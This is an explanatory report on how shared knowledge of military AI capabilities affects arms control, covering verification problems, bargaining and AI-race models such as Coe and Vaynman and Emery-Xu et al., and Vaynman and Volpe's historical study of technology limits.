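# Shared knowledge of military AI capabilities and its effect on arms control and risk reduction

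## What states would need to know to limit military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces, from software that manages spare parts to weapons that pick their own targets. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, uses "artificial intelligence" as a catch-all for techniques that let computers do what once took human cognition, such as interpreting camera images or processing language. Whether states can limit military AI, by treaty or by quiet restraint, depends partly on what they know. They need a rough idea of what the systems do and some way to tell whether a rival that has promised to hold back is doing so.

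### The main uses

In 2025 the UN secretary-general published governments' views on military AI beyond lethal autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues' summary of the report, most of the uses that governments named are only indirectly connected to firing weapons, such as intelligence and surveillance, command and control, cyber defence, logistics and training. Several of these rely on decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. For example, a program might search hours of aerial footage and propose buildings to strike. Many of the governments that replied saw the gravest risks in this use of AI to inform decisions about force.

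The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the definition scholars cite most often comes from the US Department of Defense and covers weapons that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention". The word "further" allows for the human who switches the weapon on. But autonomy comes in degrees, and there is no accepted test for whether a machine is fully autonomous. A weapon may steer itself but leave the decision to fire to a soldier, or do everything itself in one setting and very little in another. Two governments could therefore agree to restrict autonomous weapons and have different machines in mind.

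### How states limit weapons

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons, or of particular features of weapons, such as the ban on anti-personnel landmines. These agreements are explicit limits, meaning that states have written them down, whether or not they are legally binding. For example, a binding protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, while the non-binding Missile Technology Control Regime restricts exports of certain missiles.

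A tacit limit is unwritten, and each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their deployment of anti-satellite weapons this way for much of the Cold War. A norm is similar, and consists of a shared expectation about what conduct is acceptable. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of fighting between Indian and Chinese troops along their disputed Himalayan border in 2020. Both sides generally kept to an established expectation that they would not use firearms, which probably held down the number of deaths.

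Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and exchanges of information, make misjudgement less likely without limiting the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, to reduce the risk of a war starting through misunderstanding.

As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit specific to military AI, although the general law of war applies to AI weapons as it does to others. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties to the conventional weapons convention gave experts two years in November 2026 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

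Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the historical record that the legal form of an arms limit has had little effect on whether it lasts. In their account, states comply because of reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. If this is right, limits on military AI depend heavily on information, because a state cannot punish a violation it fails to notice and has little reason to fear punishment for one it can hide.

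### Two drones and three levels of knowledge

Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, each field a small armed drone. The two models have the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead, and their software can run in two modes. In approval mode, the drone finds a likely target, sends the picture to an operator and holds fire until the operator agrees. In autonomous mode, it attacks as soon as its recognition program scores the target highly enough. A mediator proposes a rule that forbids attacks without an operator's approval.

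Both governments have a reason to want a rule that drones must get permission from their controllers, and a reason to break it. CNAS pointed out in 2021 that one attraction of autonomy is that a vehicle can continue its mission after losing contact with its controllers. When the enemy jams the radio, only a drone that doesn't need permission still works. If one government keeps the rule and the other secretly breaks it, the first may lose a battle as a result. Neither will sign on trust, so each would need to know more first.

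A first needs to understand its own system. It needs to know whether its drone circles, returns or acts autonomously when the link drops in approval mode, how often autonomous mode would hit the wrong target, and how much fighting power it would lose by renouncing that mode. Militaries answer such questions through test and evaluation, the trials that establish what a system does, how reliably and under which conditions. A state may lack this knowledge even about its own weapons. The 2021 CNAS report notes that operators have sometimes misunderstood the automated systems they were running, and that accidents followed. A government that does not understand its own system cannot honestly promise to comply with a limit. It may also break the limit by mistake, and Lamberth and Scharre argue that limits that can be broken by accident are hard to maintain.

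A also needs to know about its rival's system, specifically which mode B's drones run in, how fast B could switch them, and whether A would find out in time to respond. B knows things about its own forces that A does not, which is called an information asymmetry. A can reduce it through monitoring, which means collecting information about what B does, and verification, which means judging from that information whether B complies.

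Restraint can collapse even when both sides comply and each knows that the other does. Suppose both sides have installed approval mode, and each side's spies have seen the other's software. A does not know that B has seen its software. As far as A can tell, B may believe that A's drones attack on their own and be about to unlock its own drones in response. This gives A a motive to unlock first, and B has the same motive for the same reason. The two sides lack a common understanding, in which rivals hold similar beliefs about what a technology does and each knows that the other holds them.

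States also need a shared understanding of the rule's wording. "Approval" could mean that an operator looks at each target and says yes. It could also mean that an officer clears a drone to attack any vehicle in a certain valley for the next hour. If state A has the strict reading in mind and state B the loose one, A will see B's first drone attack in the valley as cheating, even though B thinks it has complied.

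In a study cited by Lamberth and Scharre, the political scientist James Morrow examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Treaties often helped the parties coordinate on whether and how to restrain themselves, but a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other. "Unilateral restraint is rare," Morrow concluded. Victims could see much of the conduct he studied, such as the bombing of cities. The mode in which a drone was running is not obvious, so a rule restricting it would probably be harder to maintain than many of the rules in Morrow's sample.

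Not every limit needs all three levels of knowledge. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) recounts that Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it. Germany did this on its own, without inspecting other armies' bayonets. Similarly, the 2021 CNAS report notes that a state that wants humans to control every nuclear launch for its own reasons can adopt that limit without checking on others, and loses fairly little if a rival cheats. The drone rule requires more knowledge because a deceived party is worse off on the battlefield.

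### Why software is hard to judge from outside

Inspectors have told lookalike weapons apart before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons from their warheads. This worked because the difference was physical and anyone with the right instrument could measure it.

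A's and B's drones offer nothing comparable, because their capability lies in code and in the data on which engineers trained it. A "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one, as Lamberth and Scharre put it, and an observer who can see a vehicle's sensors may still not know which algorithm uses them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws the same contrast for data centres. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can tell fuel for power stations from material for bombs by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but at a data centre they would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation.

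Suppose B lets A's inspectors read the code anyway. They learn only what the drone was running that day. If software is the only difference between a legal drone and an illegal one, B can load the other version once the inspectors have gone. Lamberth and Scharre stress how much quicker that is than building another missile or enrichment plant. Slow construction has helped arms control by giving the other side some warning, but an overnight update to a whole fleet gives almost none.

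A also could not learn from the code alone how the drone would behave in a fight. Machine-learning systems can outperform humans in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change, a weakness that the 2021 CNAS report calls brittleness. B's recognition program might distinguish tanks from tractors all summer but confuse them in snow. A could have a perfect copy of the program and not know this, and B might not know it either if it had never tested the program in snow. Secrecy is therefore only part of the problem, because some of what A would like to find out is not yet known to anyone.

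A rule requiring a human operator to approve attacks would be hard to verify from the battlefield. The operator gives approval on a screen, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away, and soldiers underneath the drone see the same attack whether or not anyone approved it. A 2021 CNAS report considered whether states could mark their machines with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. A fighter pilot can already do something similar by tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. Seeing the missiles confirms that the aircraft is carrying them, but a light meant to show human control can be on when no human is in control. The report concludes that such markings would need strong incentives for honesty, and that a signal others trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

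Even an honest signal would not show what the human contributes. People tend to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias). An operator who approves every target within a second technically complies with the rule, but the result may differ little from autonomous mode.

These difficulties affect some rules more than others. Other ships can observe whether an uncrewed vessel keeps its distance, whatever code it runs, but no outsider can see whether a state is following a rule about the role of AI in nuclear command. AI may also help observers. The 2021 report left open whether the shift of military power into software would make rivals harder to assess, or whether AI-assisted intelligence would make them easier to assess.

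### Two opposed claims

One view is that shared information makes restraint possible. According to a 2022 CNAS study of past arms control, the conditions for success include clarity about what a limit forbids, the ability to comply with it and the ability to verify that others comply. All three depend largely on knowledge. If A and B could each see that the other's drones wait for an operator, and each knew that the other could see the same of its own, neither would need to unlock its drones out of fear.

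The opposite view is that sharing information can defeat restraint. To prove that its drones wait for approval, B may have to show A how the approval reaches them, and A then knows which radio link to jam. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to an attacker. Helping with safety carries a similar risk. If A teaches B to test its drones properly, there may be fewer accidents, but B also ends up with better drones. The 2021 CNAS report acknowledges this drawback in its own proposals for sharing test methods.

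Information can also change what states want. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* observes that states with strong militaries and advanced AI have seen the technology succeed on the battlefield and are wary of new law or openly oppose it. Joint trials might convince A and B that autonomous drones win whenever the radios fail, or that the other side is only months from fielding a reliable version, and both might then drop the rule. But Lamberth and Scharre find that states unsure of a new weapon's value may also refuse to give it up, in case it proves useful. They add that a ban can be easier to reach before armies rely on the weapon, which is usually when they know least about it.

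## Formal models of information and restraint

A formal model reduces a situation to a few players, their choices and how much they value each outcome, so that readers can check which conclusions follow from which assumptions. The models that bear on military AI start from a puzzle about war. Fighting is destructive, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree on that outcome in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked the same about arms races, in which states also spend heavily to reach a result they could have negotiated.

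### Why rivals hide what they know

In Fearon's example, two states have $100 to divide. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner everything. If both put their chances of winning at 50%, war is worth $30 to each of them, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting. But if both are certain they will win, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. With these numbers, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%.

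Each government knows that its estimate leaves out whatever the other is keeping secret, and sharing those secrets would reveal a bargain that both prefer to war. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain a war between rational states, so Fearon looks for reasons they would not share what they know. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge. It may also hide its strength, because a rival who knew about it could prepare, or because a surprise attack depends on secrecy.

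These motives make mere statements uninformative. Suppose A is about to seize some territory from B and will take less if B declares that it would fight. B will then declare this whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing. Fearon finds that a message can carry information if it is costly to send, as when a government mobilises troops. A promise that one's drones always wait for an operator isn't costly, so a government whose drones don't wait would make it too.

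Fearon's argument identifies a condition for war but does not predict when war will happen. Many rivals keep secrets from each other for decades without fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and goes further by treating the outbreak of any particular war as something like a coin toss.

Unlike the states in Fearon's model, the two states in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) start with no secrets from each other. Each invests in its military and then bargains with the other, and if the bargaining fails, they fight with what they have built. Across a large class of such models, both states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about exactly how much they have built, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war. States that are given better instruments for reducing uncertainty may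 therefore create new uncertainty on purpose.

Lindsey (2015) notes in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and credible ways to show what they can do. They may decline to use them, because the rival could then take countermeasures. Military AI seems especially exposed to this problem. Suppose B has a drone that navigates by comparing camera images of the ground with stored maps. B could easily prove this by flying the drone through heavy jamming in front of officers from its rival, A, but A would then stop spending on jammers and start looking for ways to fool the camera.

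Talks can also change how much states arm. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) study peace talks without a mediator, which make war less likely for any given balance of forces. But this gives a state less to fear from arming, so it arms more. In their model, the extra arming outweighs the benefit of the talks, and war becomes more frequent. They also describe a form of mediation that avoids this effect and keeps arming to a minimum.

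### When monitoring can support a deal

For Coe and Vaynman, arming differs importantly from resolve or battlefield skill because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting the other side look. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises an earlier result, reached with Alexandre Debs, that peace prevails if a state's decision to arm is perfectly visible, because the state expects to be attacked before its new weapons are ready and so does not start arming. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse to let others see whether they are arming.

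The model has two states, A and B. B can arm, and A can watch B and respond. A version in the appendix, in which both sides can arm and be monitored, gives similar results. In the drone example, B might arm through a secret programme to make the drones' autonomous mode reliable enough for war.

In each period, A either offers B a division of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects any offer, and then chooses whether to invest in arming. If B invests, A receives evidence of it with probability τ (tau). While B is closed, A relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepts. If B opens itself to monitoring, inspectors, agreed overflights or reports from B raise τ.

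Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, because A must offer an armed B more to keep the peace. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A makes better offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the better offers end. A "closed" deal, which relies only on A's own intelligence, is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The last column of the table gives invented values for a worked example.

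| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ (delta) | Weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ (lambda) | Chance that one period's investment succeeds and B is armed | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| τ (tau) | Chance that A detects an investment | To be found |
| S | Surplus from the deal: the total value of peace, less what the two sides would get between them if the deal collapsed | 1 |
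| k | What one period's investment costs B | 0.05 |
| W − V | What B expects once armed (W), less what it gets after being punished (V) | 4 |

The right side of the inequality is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B at most S as a reward for complying, and B loses that reward if A discovers the cheating. A can discover it either when the investment succeeds, which everyone in the model notices, or by detecting the investment before it succeeds.

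With λ = 0.1, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.33 and the left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ. The deal therefore holds if τ is at least about 0.27, which means A needs to catch B only about one time in four. If B can arm twice as fast, so that λ = 0.2, the temptation rises to 0.71 and the required τ to about 0.68. In the full model, S and V can change along with λ. This example leaves those changes out, so it should not be extended to extreme values.

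Fast arming makes limits on software harder to sustain. An army can switch programs quickly, cheaply and out of sight, so λ is high while k and τ are low. But the required τ also depends heavily on how much the prohibited capability is worth. In the faster case, reducing that value from 4 to 2 lowers the required τ from 0.68 to about 0.18. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons. For a state that could build them easily, a limit of one hundred needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first few weapons change the balance of power most.

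When A's own intelligence falls short, B can open up. An "open" deal must meet the same inequality with a higher τ, although the values of punishment may differ, and it must also be safe for B. If inspectors learn enough about B's weak points, A would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman's second condition is

1 + δWₐ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here Wₐ is what A expects from conflict while B is open to monitoring, and V₀ is what B gets when there is no deal. The right side is the total value of peace, which is 20 when δ = 0.95. The left side adds what A could gain by exploiting its access to what B could gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If the left side is larger, no division of the value of peace can keep both sides in the deal.

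Suppose that without a deal A gets 13 and B gets 6, and that B would get 10 once armed. With λ = 0.1, the deal survives as long as A's payoff from conflict stays below about 13.7. With λ = 0.2, the limit is about 13.3. A faster technology therefore requires more transparency but also reduces how much transparency B can accept.

Now suppose that B can safely accept monitoring only up to τ = 0.5. The slower technology needs at least 0.27, so any level between 0.27 and 0.5 will support a deal. The faster one needs at least 0.68, so no deal is possible, even if both governments would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare, and they find it in Iraq in the 1990s, between the world wars and during the Cold War.

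They also consider the case without the trade-off, in which monitoring reveals only whether B is arming. A deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. With near-certain detection, A would learn of a violation about as soon as it would have learned of open arming without a deal, so A would lose nothing by signing, and both would save the cost of the race. The result is surprising because it implies that distrust is not a basic obstacle. In the model, the states' hostility matters only because they lack a way to check compliance without helping an attacker.

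The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors must look and what else they would see. Coe and Vaynman compare warships, which are large and easy to distinguish from civilian vessels, with cyber weapons, which are neither. They also compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which is made slowly at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. Inspections also compromise a state's security less where civilian firms own the sites and a free press has already reported most of what inspectors could learn.

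*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the argument to AI using two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily a military use of a technology can be told from a civilian or permitted one. Integration is how widely the technology is spread through a state's armed forces and economy, and so how much an inspection would expose. Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish and AI is widely integrated, so *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It finds limits on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, more promising, because a state could train such systems in data centres separate from those that run its military software. Such separation is harder for the drones, whose approval setting is inside the weapon.

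Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect B and report only whether B complies. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else it learns secret. Better satellites and sensors also help by letting A see more without B's permission.

### When knowing the rival's capability makes a race riskier

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A uses monitoring to find out whether B is cheating. Other models cover what happens when rivals learn how far the other has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states that race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s.

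The winner puts the technology to use. With probability s it works, and otherwise it causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − η. The letter η (eta) stands for enmity, and at η = 1 a state minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster. State 1 therefore expects

s₁ × P(1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × P(2 wins)

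Cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning and makes its victory more dangerous.

The better performer does not always win, because research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a logistic contest function, in which a state that leads by a performance gap d wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−md))

where e is the constant 2.718 and m is the race's decisiveness. With a gap of 0.2 and m = 1, the leader wins with a probability of 0.55, little better than a coin toss. With m = 20, the same gap gives it 0.98.

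The more decisive the race, the more tempting it is to cut corners on safety. If one of two states with equal performance lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning at m = 1 rises from 50% to about 52%, which hardly justifies a 10-point increase in the risk of disaster if it wins. At m = 20, its chance rises to 88%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. It similarly divides the advantage gained by skimping on safety by the level of technological uncertainty, so ten times the uncertainty leaves a tenth of the advantage.

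Emery-Xu and colleagues then vary what the states know:

- **Unknown capabilities.** Neither state knows even its own capability. Both choose the same level of safety, and since neither can tell whether cutting corners would help, they cut relatively few.
- **Private capabilities.** Each state knows only its own. Strong states expect to win and can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble.
- **Public capabilities.** Each state knows both, and its choice depends on the gap between them.

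The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one. Whether publishing capabilities makes things safer than keeping them private depends on decisiveness (m), which is how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. Publication lowers the risk when a weak state learns it is far behind, because it then has little reason to gamble. It raises the risk when two states learn they are close, because each then has a strong reason to cut safety below the other's level. When m is low, cutting safety gains little even in a close race, so the first effect is larger and public information is safer than private. When m is high, close races become so dangerous that the second effect is larger. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the riskiest case changes from private to public information at m = 6, where a performance gap of 0.2 gives the leader a 77% chance of winning.

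The model generalises the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. This is equivalent to infinite decisiveness. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety s. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − η)s, so it would lower its own safety to that level to win, but no further. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/η. With η = 0.9, a capability lead of 0.45 permits a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.09 permits only 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

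Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and called their result a curse of too much information. In their model, however, public information is sometimes safer than private information. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster at μ = 1 is 56% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public. At μ = 3, where skill counts for much more than recklessness, the risk is 8% if capabilities are private and 16% if they are public. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that luck in research also favours openness, which considerably weakens the general case for secrecy.

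The model's historical examples illustrate how information about a rival's capabilities can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of the rush. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was public proof of a close race, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model and are too few to test it.

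The advice also depends on how hostile the states are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile or weak laggard holds back until it has caught up. A very hostile laggard close behind the leader gambles on deploying the technology, and the shared risk falls if that laggard catches up. Helping a rival make its technology safer may also reduce risk less than expected, because a state may be quicker to deploy technology it considers safer.

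If early research is less decisive than the final stage, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, states should compare capabilities early and be more careful later.

### How well the assumptions fit military AI

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A sometimes misses a violation but never detects one that didn't happen. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, although a higher rate makes deals harder to sustain because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Their inequality gives a rough estimate of this effect. If a compliant B faces a false accusation with probability f in each period, complying protects less of its reward, and f is subtracted from the bracketed term on the left. With λ = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the required τ rises from 0.27 to 0.33.

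That understates the damage. With a false alarm rate of 5%, B has a 64% chance of being falsely accused at least once over twenty periods, so the deal would probably collapse without any cheating and would be worth much less to both sides from the start. The problem could be serious for military AI, because a drone that loses its radio link and attacks because of a fault looks the same from the ground as one whose owner has unlocked autonomous mode. A could wait for more evidence before punishing B, but that would lower τ as well as f.

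The model also assumes that everyone notices when B's arming succeeds. Coe and Vaynman reason that B would reveal its new power in order to get better terms. Lindsey's argument suggests that B might prefer to hide an AI capability that A could counter. If B did hide it, A would have to rely on detection alone.

Both models treat the payoffs and the nature of the technology as known. Suppose the true λ is 0.1, so τ = 0.27 would be enough, but A believes that B could arm twice as fast. A will demand τ = 0.68, B can offer no more than 0.5, and a workable deal fails because A is wrong about the technology. The opposite mistake is worse, because if A believes that λ is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, the two may settle on τ = 0.4 and sign an agreement that B has an incentive to break. Neither mistake depends on how well A monitors B. To agree on how much monitoring they need, the two sides must first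 hold similar beliefs about how quickly the technology can change and how much it is worth.

Beliefs about decisiveness raise a similar problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know how decisive the race is (m) and know that the other knows it. They suggest an extension in which a state thinks the race is indecisive but believes that its rival thinks otherwise. That state might cut corners purely because it expects its rival to. Data on both sides' capabilities would not reduce this corner-cutting without a common understanding of how decisive the race is.

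Recent models relax some of these assumptions, but mostly for the development of frontier AI (the most capable general systems) rather than weapons. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms compete, and each is unsure whether the other is rational or will keep racing regardless of the danger. With a moderate level of trust, immediate restraint and a race to disaster are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If trust is high, rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

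In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can either move at a pace safety research can match or race ahead of it and risk a common disaster. Each firm sees what its rival has built only after a delay, during which a firm that secretly races can build a lead. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain restraint at any delay. A high enough risk makes restraint sustainable at every delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching. Transparency makes a difference only between these levels, where the firms can sustain restraint if the delay doesn't exceed a certain maximum. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every delay. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

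*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of monitoring and a deadline for acting on what is found. In the model, two countries agree to pause frontier AI development. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that the other catches in time gets 1.0, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. Deterrence at that level gives little protection, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

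States must detect cheating while they can still respond to it. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring must therefore become faster and more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring were half as expensive, but there would be no agreement if it were twice as expensive. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates matter less than the general finding that monitoring that is adequate when states sign may be inadequate later.

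Gan's model also suggests that close rivals are harder to deter. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But the model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets that monitoring might expose, and it assumes that there are no false alarms.

The number of players also matters. Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams always increase the danger when capabilities are unknown or public, but can reduce it when capabilities are private. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. A multilateral limit on drones would involve dozens of states. That paper deals with competing companies, which often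 build the systems those states would be promising to limit.

The models treat each state as a single actor, but a defence ministry may overstate the danger of inspections to hide its own failures, as Soviet leaders came to suspect of their military in the 1980s. The security ceiling on τ may then reflect what the ministry wants its government to believe. The race models also assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states take less care in a variant where the loser's technology can cause one too. That variant seems closer to military AI, since an army that comes second will still field its drones.

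Perhaps the hardest assumption to defend is that a single number can describe capability. A's drones may be better in clear weather and B's better under jamming. If each side knows its own strengths best, both may conclude that they are ahead, like Fearon's two states that each value war at $80. Fearon's remedy is to share the information, because rational people with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. But Fearon grants that real analysts may interpret the same evidence about weapons and tactics differently because war is complex, and sets this possibility aside only because it lies outside a theory of fully rational states. For AI systems whose performance changes with the weather, the terrain and the enemy's tricks, A and B could exchange every test result and still disagree about who would win.

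## What past arms control shows about shared knowledge

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements limiting their weapons, though they never agreed on who would win a war between them. They only had to agree on narrower questions, such as how many missiles each side had and whether either could hide more. Rivals have succeeded in limiting some weapons this way and failed with others, and political scientists have compared the attempts to find out why.

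### Twenty-four technologies compared

The broadest comparison is *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe (2023). They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They coded some technologies twice because these had changed so much over time, which makes 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on distinguishability and integration, the two properties that *The Manhattan Trap* applies to AI. They then looked at which limits states had agreed on and where talks had failed.

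The distinguishability rating depends on whether the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, whether engineers develop it differently, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. A battleship scores high because it has armour and heavy guns that cargo ships lack. Biological agents score low, partly because they are microscopic and many have peaceful uses.

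Integration depends on how many jobs a technology does and how little each extra unit costs. Vaynman and Volpe rated it separately for armed forces and the civilian economy, since integration can differ between them. Armies use armoured vehicles for many purposes, while civilians use them for little beyond secure transport. Only specialised military units handled chemical weapons, but the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

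| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970 and early space technology. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and machine guns. States reached many agreements, which they checked through their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements by accepting close inspections or banning only a narrow activity. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

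A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to look closely. But nuclear plants are separate from most military activity, so full access to one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no fears about exposing their military forces. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it knew they had no secret bomb programme.

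An inspector inside a shipyard could learn a great deal about a navy, but an observer outside can usually recognize a battleship.

Vaynman and Volpe call cases that are hard to distinguish and highly integrated a "dead zone", where states need close inspections but can't accept them because they would reveal too much else. They rate early drones as easy to distinguish, and states agreed to some limits on them. Commercial competition then moved drones into the dead zone by making small ones cheap and useful for many jobs, and many military models now look like civilian ones. To check that a civilian factory wasn't secretly making armed drones, inspectors would have to see how many drones the country could build in a war and how its firms make drone power systems. Cyber weapons are even harder to find because they are code that runs on ordinary computers, so inspectors would have to search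 machines full of other secrets.

The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

### How far to trust the pattern

Vaynman and Volpe were testing their own theory and knew how the negotiations had ended. Knowing that talks collapsed over verification may make a researcher more likely to rate the weapon as hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe published their coding rules and a study of every case, so others can check the ratings, but rating a technology "high" or "low" still takes judgement. The groups at the two extremes are also small, and one of the five dead-zone cases is motor vehicles, which governments had strong reasons to keep whether or not anyone could inspect them.

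Technologies that moved between groups are better evidence, because the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s, American analysts could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons fairly easily, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. During the 1970s, satellites gained many more military and commercial uses, and engineers built spacecraft that could dock with others. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s.

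Bad relations can't fully explain this, because the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress.

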